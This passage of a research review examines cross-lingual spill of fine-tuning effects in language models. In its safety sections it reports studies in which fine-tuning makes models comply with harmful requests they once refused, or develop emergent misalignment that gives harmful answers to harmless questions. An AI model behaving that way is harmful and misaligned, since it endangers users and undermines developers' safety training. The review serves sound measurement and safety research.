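Weeber and colleagues tested for differences, not for equivalence, so their result leaves open whether the spill was equally large in all languages. A claim about the training recipe would also need an interval that includes the variation between seeds, because another run might have moved Spanish further than German. Their evidence is stronger on the direction of the spill, since opinions moved in the trained direction in all five languages, in two models, and after both left-wing and right-wing training.

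All five languages are European and have plenty of training text. Weeber and colleagues point out that Choenni and colleagues (2024), who studied twelve languages including non-Western ones, did find differences between languages after fine-tuning on cultural values.

Their finding that opinions barely differ between languages before training is also far from universal. Several other studies used the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places respondents on an economic and a social axis. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the results of seven models varied significantly across 14 languages, and *Navigating the Political Compass* (2025) reports that the prompt language strongly influenced the results of 15 models. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), changing the language often moved a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points on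 the compass, which was usually too little to change the order of the political personas the researchers had assigned to it.

Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared five models in English, Spanish and French. Switching from English to Spanish or French reversed the order of four or five of the ten pairs of models on an axis. The broad pattern remained with new translations, but the size of particular differences, and sometimes their sign, depended on the wording and the choice of questionnaire.

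These differences are within finished models, so they are not spill. If a translation always makes a model look 0.5 points more left-wing, the error cancels when researchers subtract the score before training from the score after. It does not cancel if training changes the answers to some wordings more than others, so a claim about the sign of spill in opinions is safer if it holds on more than one questionnaire.

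### A Socratic persona trained in Slovak

In *Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models*, Malíčková (2026) trained models to challenge users with short questions instead of reassuring them at length. For example, when a user said they were very tired, the trained model replied "From what?" Malíčková first fine-tuned the models with LoRA on 1,458 conversation pairs, then applied DPO to 440 pairs of answers, in which the preferred answer was a brief question and the other was a long, compliant reply.

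The test used statements, translated into seven languages, in which users make excuses, put things off or express doubt. Malíčková counted a reply as a question if it ended in a question mark. The confidence intervals below are based on these counts.

| Language | Replies ending in a question | 95% interval for the true rate | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 6 of 10 | 26–88% | 4.1 |
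| English | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | 4.8 |
| French | 2 of 10 | 3–56% | 5.3 |
| Italian | 1 of 10 | 0–45% | 5.1 |
| Slovak (source) | 0 of 10 | 0–31% | 3.2 |
| German | 0 of 10 | 0–31% | 5.6 |
| Portuguese | 0 of 10 | 0–31% | 5.8 |

Replies averaged fewer than six words in all seven languages. Malíčková gives no baseline for each language, but the untrained Llama model averaged more than 18 words on the same kind of test. Replies averaged 95 words after the LoRA stage alone, so the brevity came from DPO. This is the clearer of the two results, because the choice of scenarios is unlikely to explain such short replies in every language.

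The habit of asking questions carried over unevenly. If the true rate were the same in every language, 12 questions among 70 replies would be spread this unevenly by chance only about 0.2% of the time. Ten scenarios per language are enough to suggest that this model's question rate varied with the language, but too few to rank most of the languages. A gap as large as the one between Spanish and English would arise by chance 37% of the time, and one as large as the gap between English and Slovak 21% of the time. The German and Portuguese scores of 0 out of 10 are compatible with a true rate of 30%, so they do not show that the habit failed to carry over.

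The Slovak score is the most puzzling. The model asks no questions in Slovak, its training language, so by this measure it apparently didn't learn the habit there, and it is unclear what carried over to Spanish. The training language is also uncertain, because Malíčková labels Slovak as the source but repeatedly describes the training conversations as multilingual. If they included Spanish, the Spanish result isn't spill.

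Malíčková attributes the low scores to distance between languages and to how the model splits unfamiliar words into fragments. Distance explains these figures poorly, because Portuguese, the closest relative of Spanish in the table, scored 0 while Spanish scored 6.

Another test in the same paper measured how often the model asked a question at any point in a longer exchange. Spanish again reached 60%, but German rose to about 48%, level with English, while Slovak reached only 6.9%. Malíčková warns that the two measures are not comparable. The test had 126 scenarios, or 18 per language if evenly divided, but 18 replies cannot produce a rate of 60% or 6.9%, so it is unclear how many replies each percentage is based on.

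Malíčková searched over 81 combinations of training settings with five seeds each, which accounts for the paper's 405 training jobs. But that search measured only the loss on held-out conversations. We don't know how much the question rates vary between seeds, so a new run with the same settings might have favoured German over Spanish.

### Surface habits, stances and interactive behaviour

The two studies suggest that some kinds of learned behaviour carry over between languages better than others. Reply length is a surface habit, which a model can follow regardless of what the user said. A political opinion is a stance on content, so the model has to match a German sentence with an English one that makes the same claim. Asking a good question is an interactive behaviour, because it depends on what the user just said and on what would move the conversation forward.

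Short replies may carry over because a model can end them early with little knowledge of the language. Opinions may carry over because the middle layers represent the same claim similarly in several languages. Transfer can fail in more ways for questions, which have to fit the user's situation and take the right grammatical form in each language.

However, the evidence for this distinction is weak. The political study and the persona study used different training languages and different tests, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the kind of behaviour. Malíčková's results allow a comparison within one experiment, but the model had learned brevity in Slovak and apparently had not learned to ask questions, so the contrast may reflect what it learned rather than what carried over. Checking for a final question mark is also a crude measure, because the mark is itself a surface feature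 and any irrelevant question would count.

A fairer comparison would match behaviours by how strongly the model shows them in the source language. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, made such a comparison across subjects instead of languages. They trained five models either to give unsafe advice or to flatter users on one subject, such as medicine, and tested them on others. They then fitted a line to the rates:

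Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. If α is 0 and β is 1, the rates on the trained subject and the new one are equal. If β is 0.5 instead, a rate of 90% on the trained subject corresponds to about 74% on the new one.

Flattery rates on new subjects were nearly equal to those on the trained subject. Unsafe advice carried over less strongly. For example, β from extreme sports to medicine was between 0.39 and 0.66 in four of the models and 0.16 in the fifth. Training only the last three layers gave a lower β for unsafe advice than training only the first three, but the choice of layers made little difference for flattery.

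These results support the idea that some behaviours carry over more readily than others, but they do not show that the same behaviours would carry over more readily between languages. To apply the method to languages, researchers would need models that show the behaviour at a range of rates in the source language, and Malíčková's Slovak score of zero is only one data point.

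## Refusals and harmful answers after fine-tuning in one language

Fine-tuning can make a model comply with harmful requests that it used to refuse, even when the training data is harmless. It can also make a model give harmful answers to harmless questions. This is called emergent misalignment, and it usually follows narrow training on bad examples. Researchers have studied both problems across languages.

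### Harmless training data in nine languages

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues built a dataset of 1,000 English prompts with answers for *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (ICML 2026). A language model wrote the examples, and the researchers checked by hand that none touched on safety. They then machine-translated the dataset into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog.

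They fine-tuned six small models on one language at a time: Llama-3.2 (1 and 3 billion weights), Qwen3 (0.6 and 4 billion), and Gemma-3 (1 and 4 billion). For each combination of model and language, they did three LoRA runs with different seeds, each for one epoch (one pass through the data).

All nine datasets contain the same examples, so differences between source languages cannot come from the choice of examples, though they can come from translation errors. Native speakers checked a tenth of each translated dataset and judged 17% of the Irish examples inaccurate, compared with 1–2% in the other languages. The Irish results are therefore the least reliable.

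The safety test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests on 44 topics. The score is the compliance rate, the percentage of requests that the model fulfils, so a higher score is worse. Native speakers reviewed the translations of all the requests and rewrote the faulty translations. A translation program turned the replies from the non-English tests into English, and then a grading model judged all the replies.

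Hawkins and colleagues tested each fine-tuned model in English and in the language of its training data. Only the English tests of models fine-tuned in another language measure spill. In the other tests, the training and test languages are the same, so those results belong on the diagonal of the spill matrix.

The main experiment therefore fills only the English column of the spill matrix. It does not test models in Hindi after fine-tuning them in English, which is the combination that matters to a company that fine-tunes in English and has users in India.

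The paper lists exact rates for the smallest model in each family after training on English, Portuguese or Hindi. Each "after" figure is an average over three seeds.

| Model | Trained on | Compliance with English requests | Spill into English, in points | Compliance with requests in the training language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | – | (same test) |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | +41.8 | 17.7% → 60.3% |
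| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | +46.6 | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | – | (same test) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | +15.0 | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | +16.0 | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | – | (same test) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | −10.7 | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | −46.7 | 42.3% → 4.8% |

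In each of these models, Portuguese and Hindi training moved English compliance in the same direction as English training did. That direction depended on the model, and the training language affected the size of the change. In Qwen3-0.6B, for example, Hindi training lowered English compliance more than four times as much as Portuguese training did. This is what one would expect if almost any fine-tuning, in any language, shifts a given model's refusals in a particular direction.

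In the other results, the direction of the change depended on the model. Both Llama models complied with more English requests after training in any of the nine languages. Gemma-3-1B complied with far more after training in every language except Irish, while Qwen3-0.6B complied with fewer after training in every language except Chinese. Gemma-3-4B hardly changed after English training and generally complied with fewer English requests after training in the other languages. The two Gemma models moved in opposite directions on the same data, so a result for one model is a poor guide even to a larger model from the same family.

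Spill can also have the opposite sign from the effect in the training language. Training Llama-3.2-1B in Hindi raised its compliance with English requests by 16.0 points and lowered its compliance with Hindi requests by 9.3 points.

After training on Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many Portuguese requests as before. This rise was in the training language, so it isn't spill. A developer who tested the model only in English would probably have missed the problem, because its English compliance generally fell after training in other languages.

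Hawkins and colleagues conclude that training in languages other than English tends to amplify the change in safety. In two thirds of cases, compliance in the training language rose by a larger factor than English compliance did after English training. But rates in the other languages usually start lower, so the same rise in percentage points gives a larger factor. In Gemma-3-1B, Hindi training multiplied Hindi compliance by 2.5, while English training multiplied English compliance by 2.2. Hindi compliance rose by fewer percentage points, 25.4 against 35.3 for English, so this case shows amplification only when the change is measured as a ratio.

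The researchers repeated the runs in the table with a gentler training setting. All six spill values kept their sign, but some changed a lot in size. Spill from Portuguese to English fell from 41.8 to 6.6 points in Gemma-3-1B and went from −10.7 to −14.6 in Qwen3-0.6B.

They also fine-tuned three larger models, with 8 to 14 billion weights, on English and on Hindi. The Qwen models again complied less after training, and Llama-3.1-8B again complied with more English requests. English training affected English compliance more than Hindi training did in Llama-3.1-8B, but Hindi training had a much larger effect in Llama-3.2-1B.

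Hawkins and colleagues found no significant correlation, in any of the six models, between how much data the source language has online and the change in English compliance. They measured online data on a six-level scale because developers don't publish how much text in each language a model has seen. The two highest correlations were 0.57 and 0.56. With only nine languages, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

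### Three seeds, but no measure of spread

In its text and tables, the paper gives compliance rates only as averages over three seeds, without standard deviations, confidence intervals or results for single runs. The closest thing to evidence on spread is a set of sample prompts for which the model gave no harmful answer in any of the three runs when trained and tested in English, but gave one in all three runs with some other combination of training and test languages. The researchers chose these prompts as illustrations, so the results show that a difference can be consistent for a particular prompt, but not how much the overall rate varies between seeds.

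If the replies to the 440 requests are independent and the true rate is 50%, chance variation in the replies alone gives a single run a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, and an average of three runs 1.4 points. Differences between the trained models add more noise, which may be larger.

A seed effect would have to be very large to reverse the 46.6-point spill from Hindi to English in Gemma-3-1B. The 6.6-point spill from Portuguese to English under the gentler setting is much less secure. English compliance also rose in both Llama models after training in each of the eight other languages, which adds some support. However, the eight comparisons for each model are not independent, because they use the same starting rate. If that rate was measured too low, all eight changes would look too positive.

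### Changes in capability do not predict changes in safety

A stable score on a general knowledge test does not show that fine-tuning has left a model's refusals unchanged. Hawkins and colleagues compared models' compliance with harmful requests to their scores on TinyMMLU, a shortened test of general knowledge, and the relationship differed between models. In Gemma-3-1B, the versions with higher knowledge scores also complied with more harmful requests, and Llama-3.2-3B showed a weaker relationship of the same kind. In Llama-3.2-1B, compliance rose while knowledge scores fell. In the other three models, compliance generally fell while knowledge scores rose or stayed level.

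Hawkins and colleagues also measured how often the models fulfilled harmless requests. In Gemma-3-1B, this rate hardly changed while compliance with harmful requests rose sharply, so the model had not just become more willing to answer in general. In Qwen3-0.6B, both rates fell. The researchers suspect that this model, the smallest of the six, was losing its general ability, so the drop in its compliance with harmful requests in Hindi, from 42.3% to 4.8%, is doubtful evidence of better safety. When they trained models for five epochs instead of one, compliance with harmful requests often fell to zero, which they also attribute to a collapse in ability.

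They then measured how far fine-tuning shifted the difference between each model's average internal activity on 44 harmful prompts and on 44 harmless ones. English training caused the largest shift in five of the six models, yet the English-trained versions often stayed closest to their original compliance rate. In the Llama models, the smallest shifts came with the largest rises in compliance, but in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, small shifts came with more refusals. The size of the shift therefore does not indicate whether the spill raised or lowered compliance.

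### Emergent misalignment from English training

The second problem, harmful answers to harmless questions, needs its own tests. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) produced emergent misalignment in a model, but a standard test of harmful requests showed no strong sign of it. The benign fine-tuning study used SORRY-Bench, which also consists of harmful requests, so its results reveal little about emergent misalignment.

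In *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, da Matta, Adesina and colleagues study this problem across languages. They fine-tuned models with 3.35 billion weights, from the multilingual family introduced in *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026), on harmful English text. They then tested the models in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. The seven directed pairs all have English as the source, so they fill part of the English row of a spill matrix, whereas the benign study fills the English column.

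Misaligned answers appeared in all eight languages, but to different degrees. The abstract gives no rates for individual languages, so the size of the differences is unclear. *Tiny Aya in the wild* (2026), Cohere's overview of projects that use its model, also reports that the strength of transfer varied widely between language pairs.

Da Matta and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that the effect spreads through parts of the model that languages share. They found what appears to be a single "misalignment direction", a pattern of internal activity associated with misaligned answers in several languages. Transfer was also strongest in languages whose internal representations overlap most with this direction.

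Earlier work makes such a direction plausible. Soligo et al. showed in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that models fine-tuned on different bad datasets end up with the same linear representation of misalignment, which researchers can use to control the behaviour. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) describes a small set of pathways that several languages share when a model refuses harmful requests.

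The link between overlap and transfer is only a correlation across eight languages. A model may be better at Portuguese than at Yoruba, which could both make its representation of Portuguese more similar to that of English and help it write coherent harmful answers in Portuguese. Overlap and transfer would then rise together even if the shared direction did not cause the transfer.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) compared the internal directions that models use for refusal in different languages. How similar two directions were did not reliably match how well behaviour transferred between the languages. In the layer used to extract the English direction, the Belarusian direction was similar to it, but the Bashkir and Tajik directions were almost at right angles to it. Those two resembled the English direction in other layers, so measuring only one layer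 can miss the similarity.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that harmful prompts in low-resource languages connect only weakly with a model's internal patterns for safety in English, and its conclusion calls this evidence correlational too. A more direct test would be to suppress the shared direction in the misaligned model and check whether harmful answers become rarer in every language.

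Like harmful behaviour, the effects of English safety training can spread to other languages, but they do so unreliably. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment* (2026), DPO training only in English did not make models safe in other languages, even for the kinds of harm that the training covered. Training on several languages improved safety without lowering scores on a multilingual knowledge test. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, English safety examples helped Llama in other languages but made Gemma much less safe.

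### Confused and wrong-language replies

Many safety tests classify replies as safe or unsafe, but some replies are neither refusals nor harmful answers. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* reports how Tiny Aya handled harmful prompts that mixed two languages. Even before fine-tuning, about 30% of its replies were confused, meaning that the model answered in the wrong language, treated the prompt as something to translate, or wrote nonsense. A test with only two categories would have scored 96% of the replies as safe, although the model refused only 66% of the requests.

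This can make safety appear to change. Suppose fine-tuning helps this model understand the prompts, so half of the confused replies become harmful answers. The safe score falls from 96% to 81%, although the model refuses as often as before. If the same replies become refusals instead, the refusal rate rises from 66% to 81% and the safe score stays at 96%. Prompts in a single language may cause less confusion, but a weak model can misunderstand those too.

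SORRY-Bench's compliance rate has the same weakness, because a confused reply counts as non-compliance. Some of the low starting rates for Portuguese and Hindi requests may therefore reflect the models' poor skills in those languages. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that compliance in the training language may have risen partly because the models got better at that language. This matters less for spill into English, which the models probably knew best before fine-tuning.

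Replies in the wrong language are the greater concern when measuring spill. Hawkins and colleagues noticed that models answered English requests in the language of their training data in a small number of tests. This happened less often in larger models, but they don't give a rate. If the grader marked such replies as non-compliant, English compliance would look lower than it was. That error could exaggerate the fall in Qwen3-0.6B, but it could not produce the rises in the Llama models or in Gemma-3-1B.

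Errors in translating the replies back into English affect only the tests in the training language. Reviewers found 74% of these translations accurate for Irish and Tagalog, and more than 90% for the other languages.

### Incoherent replies and loss of ability

The EMERGE benchmark, which Domingues and colleagues introduce in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, has several checks for these problems. Judge models score every reply for coherence and harmful behaviour, and only coherent replies count towards the rate of misaligned answers.

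Leaving out incoherent replies can distort the result. Suppose a model gives 100 coherent replies before training, 20 of them misaligned. After training it still gives 20 misaligned replies, but 30 of the others have become incoherent. The misaligned share of coherent replies rises from 20% to about 29%, because only 70 coherent replies remain. If incoherent replies counted as safe, the rate would stay at 20%. Researchers therefore need to report how many replies were incoherent, whichever rule they use.

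Fine-tuning can make a model's answers much less coherent. Coherence fell in all eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested, by 26.5 points in Qwen3-8B but by almost nothing in Qwen3.8-27B. The loss also depends on the training data. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that a model trained on insecure code gave incoherent replies 33% of the time, compared with less than 1% for models trained on harmful text. The Tiny Aya study used text, so its fine-tuning may have reduced coherence only slightly. But a small model's answers in Hausa or Yoruba could still be much less coherent than a large model's answers in English.

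EMERGE also tests knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following. If these scores drop by more than 5 points on average while misalignment rises, the benchmark flags the result as possibly confounded. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 points and had the largest rise in misalignment, so part of that rise may be due to a loss of ability. EMERGE also leaves out test prompts on the same subject as the training data, to exclude direct effects of training such as a model trained on bad medical advice giving more of it.

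EMERGE scores eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, because a single overall rate can miss a change in one of them. After training on insecure code, models gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions that most studies use, but their scores for discrimination had moved 18% of the way from the starting rate to the worst possible rate. Similarly, a model might misbehave equally often in two languages but in different ways, with more deception in one and more abuse in the other.

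### Length of the training answers

Features of the training data unrelated to its content can also change a model's behaviour. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, and then on risky advice again. The first phase produced emergent misalignment. The second phase looked like a quick and lasting repair, because 40 safe examples were enough to remove most of the misalignment and the model stayed aligned through the third phase.

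But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and the model became misaligned again in the third phase. They still confirm that emergent misalignment occurs, so the difference in length explains the apparent repair but not the misalignment. They used one model and mainly one dataset, though they saw similar trends with medical advice.

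Answer length is hard to hold constant across languages because the same sentence often takes more tokens in, for example, Hindi than in English. Translated datasets can therefore match in content but differ in the number of tokens per answer. Hawkins and colleagues do not report matching the lengths, so length might explain part of the difference between Hindi and Portuguese training in their table.

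The Tiny Aya study used only English fine-tuning data, so differences in training length cannot explain why transfer was stronger in some languages than in others, though they could still affect how misaligned the model became overall.

### How the two multilingual studies fare

The benign fine-tuning study passes the capability check because Hawkins and colleagues tested knowledge and compliance with harmless requests as well as safety. The results of these tests cast doubt on the apparent safety gains in Qwen3-0.6B but support the finding that Gemma-3-1B lost some of its refusals. The study did not separately score coherence or the language of the replies, so the evidence on both is indirect.

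It also has no second harmless dataset as a control. The results therefore show what fine-tuning on these 1,000 examples did in each language, but not whether other harmless examples would have done the same. The evidence for positive spill into English is strongest in the Llama models and Gemma-3-1B, where the rises were often large and wrong-language replies cannot explain them.

The abstract of *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* mentions no benign control, coherence score, capability test or repeated seeds. Emergent misalignment appeared outside English, but it transferred unevenly, for which there are at least two possible explanations. Misaligned tendencies may be weaker in some languages, or the model may write those languages too poorly for its harmful answers to count. Coherence scores and refusal rates for each language, before and after training, would help distinguish these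 explanations.

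## When the effect from A to B differs from the effect from B to A

Researchers often use "asymmetric" to describe two different findings about cross-lingual spill. Target-dependence means that training on one source language affects some target languages more than others. Researchers can show this by training on one language and testing in several others. Direction-dependence means that the spill from A to B differs from the spill from B to A. To show this, they have to train one model on A and another on B, then test each in the other language.

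### Target-dependence and direction-dependence

Neither finding implies the other. In this invented spill matrix, English training helps Arabic four times as much as Hindi, yet every pair of languages has the same spill in both directions:

| Invented example: spill in percentage points | Tested in English | Tested in Hindi | Tested in Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on English | – | +2 | +8 |
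| Trained on Hindi | +2 | – | +5 |
| Trained on Arabic | +8 | +5 | – |

Suppose instead that training on English raises scores in both other languages by 5 points, and training on Hindi raises scores in both others by 2. Each source has the same effect on all its targets, but the spill from English to Hindi is 5 points and the spill from Hindi to English is 2.

Spill depends on the target if cells in the same row of the spill matrix differ, and on direction if the A-to-B cell differs from the B-to-A cell. A study that fills only one row or one column has no such pair to compare, so neither the Tiny Aya study nor the benign fine-tuning study can show whether spill in harmful behaviour depends on direction.

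*When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (Chauhan, Butler and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of target-dependence in tool use. It studies models that pass a user's request to other software, such as a food-ordering service. A model often picks the right service but fills in the details in the wrong language. For example, when a user asks in Spanish for "pan sin gluten", the model enters "gluten-free bread", and the order can fail.

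Chauhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B only on Spanish requests, then measured how often it filled in the details in the user's language. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers to each request and training favours the answers that score above the group's average.

| Details in the user's language | Before training | After fine-tuning on Spanish | After reinforcement learning on Spanish |
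|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 39.2% | 57.0% | 56.1% |
| French | 42.5% | 63.4% | 59.9% |
| Dutch | 55.2% | 53.3% | 57.2% |

Fine-tuning on Spanish raised the Italian score by 18 points and the French score by 21, while the Dutch score fell by 2. The contrast between Dutch and the other two languages is too large to be an accident of which requests were in the test. The fall in Dutch could be such an accident, because a single score near 55% would have a standard error of 1.7 points even if all 832 requests in the dataset had been in the test. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of checkpoint (the saved version of the model that researchers test). On another Spanish test, the fine-tuned model scored 63.8% after a fixed amount of training and 79.1% when Chauhan and colleagues picked the checkpoint that did best on validation data. They give one figure per setting, so it is unclear whether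 Spanish fine-tuning harms Dutch or just fails to help it.

Chauhan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning taught the model a more general rule, to match the user's language. But the two methods have almost the same average over Italian, French and Dutch, 57.9% for fine-tuning and 57.7% for reinforcement learning, so the main support for this suggestion is a 4-point gap in Dutch. They did not train on any of these three languages, so the study provides no evidence on whether the effect from one language to another differs from the effect in reverse.

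### Why one plain training step has equal effects in both directions

As derived earlier, a small gradient descent step on source language s changes the loss in target language t by about −η(g_t · g_s). Swapping the two languages gives −η(g_s · g_t), which is the same number. In the earlier example with gradients (3, 1) and (1, 1), a step in either language lowers the other's loss by 0.04.

This result holds if both runs start from the same weights, take one small step of plain gradient descent with the same learning rate, and use the same loss for training and testing in each language. It also holds for LoRA if the gradients are taken with respect to the small added matrices instead of the full weights.

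The dot product of the two languages' gradients is the same in both directions, however unequal the languages are. Researchers often attribute asymmetry to models having seen far more English than, say, Turkish. That imbalance shapes both gradients, but it can make the effect depend on direction only if the experiment breaks one of the conditions above.

Normalisation can also make equal spill look unequal. In the example, dividing the spill by the target language's own gain gives 0.04/0.02 = 2 from English to Hindi and 0.04/0.10 = 0.4 from Hindi to English. Some of the asymmetry in normalised tables, such as the transfer matrix for speech models, may therefore come from the divisor.

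### What breaks the symmetry

Unequal starting scores are the simplest cause of such a difference. Suppose that training in either language improves the other by the same 0.4 in log-odds. A language that starts at 50% rises to 59.9%, a gain of nearly 10 points, while one that starts at 95% rises to 96.6%, a gain of less than 2, because it is already close to 100%.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights, can have a larger effect. Most fine-tuning uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. On the first step, this leaves little more than the sign of each gradient, so every weight moves by about the same amount. Take an English gradient of (3, 1), a Hindi gradient of (−1, 2) and a learning rate of 0.01:

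| Optimiser | Change in Hindi loss after an English step | Change in English loss after a Hindi step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Adam, first step | −0.01 | +0.02 |

With plain gradient descent, training on each language slightly harms the other. With Adam, training on English helps Hindi, but training on Hindi harms English. This is because Adam rescales the source gradient but not the target gradient, so swapping the languages changes the product of the two.

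Many training programs also clip gradients, shortening any gradient above a set length. Clipping a single step can change the size of the spill but not its sign. If the limit is 1, clipping shrinks the gradient (3, 1) by a factor of 3.2 and (1, 1) by a factor of 1.4. In the earlier example, the English step would then lower the Hindi loss by 0.013, and the Hindi step would lower the English loss by 0.028.

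Symmetry also fails when researchers measure something other than the training loss. If a company fine-tunes on customer-service transcripts and measures refusals, the spill from English to Hindi depends on the dot product of the gradient of Hindi refusals and the gradient of the English transcripts. The spill from Hindi to English depends on the dot product of the gradient of English refusals and the gradient of the Hindi transcripts, and the two products need not be equal. Almost every experiment on opinions, style or safety measures something other than the training loss. Even a test on held-out questions of the same kind departs from it slightly, because the training and test examples differ.

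Poor data makes the effects in the two directions differ only if it affects training and testing differently. In the benign fine-tuning study, for example, the Irish training data contained translation errors, but native speakers had corrected the Irish test requests. The errors would distort spill from Irish to English but not spill from English to Irish, which depends on the test requests.

Finally, the two effects can have the same sign early in training and opposite signs at the end, because real training takes many steps and the two runs end at different weights. Imagine a model with a single weight w, which starts at 0. The English loss is (w − 1)² and the Hindi loss is (w − 3)². After one small step in either language, the loss in the other falls by about 0.12. If training continues until each loss reaches its minimum, English training stops at w = 1 and lowers the Hindi loss from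 9 to 4. Hindi training stops at w = 3 and raises the English loss from 1 to 4, although a short Hindi run would have lowered it.

### Donors and recipients among eleven languages

Dymkiewicz and colleagues have the largest set of results for both directions. They used nine models, with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights, and eleven languages: English, German, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Indonesian, Chinese, Bengali, Hindi and Arabic. The four tests were ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA and Global-MMLU-Lite, which covers general knowledge.

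They trained each model separately on each of the 44 combinations of test and language, with three seeds, for 1,188 training runs in total. They then tested every trained model on 400 questions from each of the 44 combinations. They used AdamW with clipping, trained for up to three epochs, kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, and measured accuracy rather than loss. Each of these choices departs from the conditions for symmetry.

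The results fall into three groups, which Dymkiewicz and colleagues call transfer regimes. Harm here means a fall of at least one point.

| What differs between training and test | Mean change, in points | Median change | Share of cases that improved | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | +1.25 | +0.50 | 66.4% | 7.1% |
| Test only | +0.81 | +0.17 | 56.9% | 11.4% |
| Both | +0.78 | +0.17 | 57.7% | 9.5% |

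Training on the same test in another language produced about 62% of the gain from training on it in the target language. Training on a different test had about the same effect on average whether or not the language also differed.

The matrix for the first row of this table, averaged over tests and models, shows the effects in both directions. All its cells are positive, so the two effects differ in size but never in sign.

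| Pair | Spill from the first language to the second | Spill in the other direction |
|---|---|---|
| French and Spanish | 2.45 | 0.87 |
| Portuguese and Spanish | 2.99 | 1.50 |
| French and Italian | 2.19 | 0.85 |
| Bengali and Hindi | 1.09 | 0.67 |
| English and French | 1.61 | 1.60 |

Among the 55 language pairs, the effects in the two directions differ by a median of 0.35 points. Only four pairs differ by more than a point, and three of those include Spanish. Thirteen pairs differ by less than a tenth of a point. Dymkiewicz and colleagues give no margin of error for the cells, so many of the smaller differences may be noise.

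Spanish gains more than it gives in all ten of its pairs. This suggests that much of the asymmetry comes from the general roles of particular languages and not from anything special about a pair. A simple model expresses the idea:

S(s→t) = m + d_s + r_t

Here m is the overall average, d_s is how much better than average s works as a source (a donor), and r_t is how much more than average t gains as a target (a recipient). The difference between the two directions is then

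S(a→b) − S(b→a) = (d_a − r_a) − (d_b − r_b)

Under this model, a pair is symmetric only if the difference between giving and receiving is the same for both languages. Portuguese gives 1.50 points on average and receives 1.21, while Spanish gives 1.18 and receives 2.13. With a small correction for the empty diagonal, these averages predict that the effect from Portuguese to Spanish will exceed the reverse effect by about 1.1 points. The actual difference is 1.5 points, so the averages account for most of it.

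Averages for source languages range from 0.97 (Bengali) to 1.53 (English), while those for target languages range from 0.60 (Bengali) to 2.13 (Spanish). When targets vary much more than sources, the difference between directions is roughly r_b − r_a. In these results, the effect therefore depends on direction largely because it depends on the target language.

But Spanish is the best recipient only when ranked by mean gain. Its median gain is 0.71 points, the same as for English and below the 0.92 for Chinese, and its share of improved cases (65.3%) is slightly below the overall share. Its high mean must come from a minority of very large gains, which may be mostly on TruthfulQA, the benchmark that also dominates the overall mean. Dymkiewicz and colleagues have released the result for every combination, so other researchers can check this.

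### How much the target language explains

Dymkiewicz and colleagues also used a mixed-effects regression to estimate how much of the variance in the changes was due to the model, the source and the target, and how much was left unexplained.

| Share of variance | Model | Source | Target | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the language differs | 4.2% | 8.8% | 75.4% | 11.6% |
| Only the test differs | 8.7% | 2.0% | 48.6% | 40.8% |
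| Both differ | 10.5% | 5.5% | 57.1% | 26.9% |
| Only the language differs, Global-MMLU alone | 16.6% | 14.2% | 52.3% | 16.9% |

The target language has the largest share in every row. Dymkiewicz and colleagues conclude that how much a language can gain matters far more than which language supplies the training data.

Their Consistency Index makes this conclusion less secure. For each source, it measures how far the nine models agree on which targets gain most, by averaging Kendall's τ over all pairs of models. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. When only the language differed, the median across sources was 0.03. At that value, two models agree on which of two targets gains more, such as Italian or Arabic, only about 51–52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

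A value this low is hard to reconcile with a target share of 75%. If the target language itself explained that much, and the residuals of different models were independent and roughly normal, τ would be about 0.67. The mismatch may arise because the target share includes differences between tests. A target is a combination of a test and a language, so an analysis that pools the tests could attribute these differences to the target. The average gains on the four tests have more than ten times the variance of the averages for the eleven target languages. The Global-MMLU row avoids this problem because it uses a single test, and the target's share there is smaller, though still the largest.

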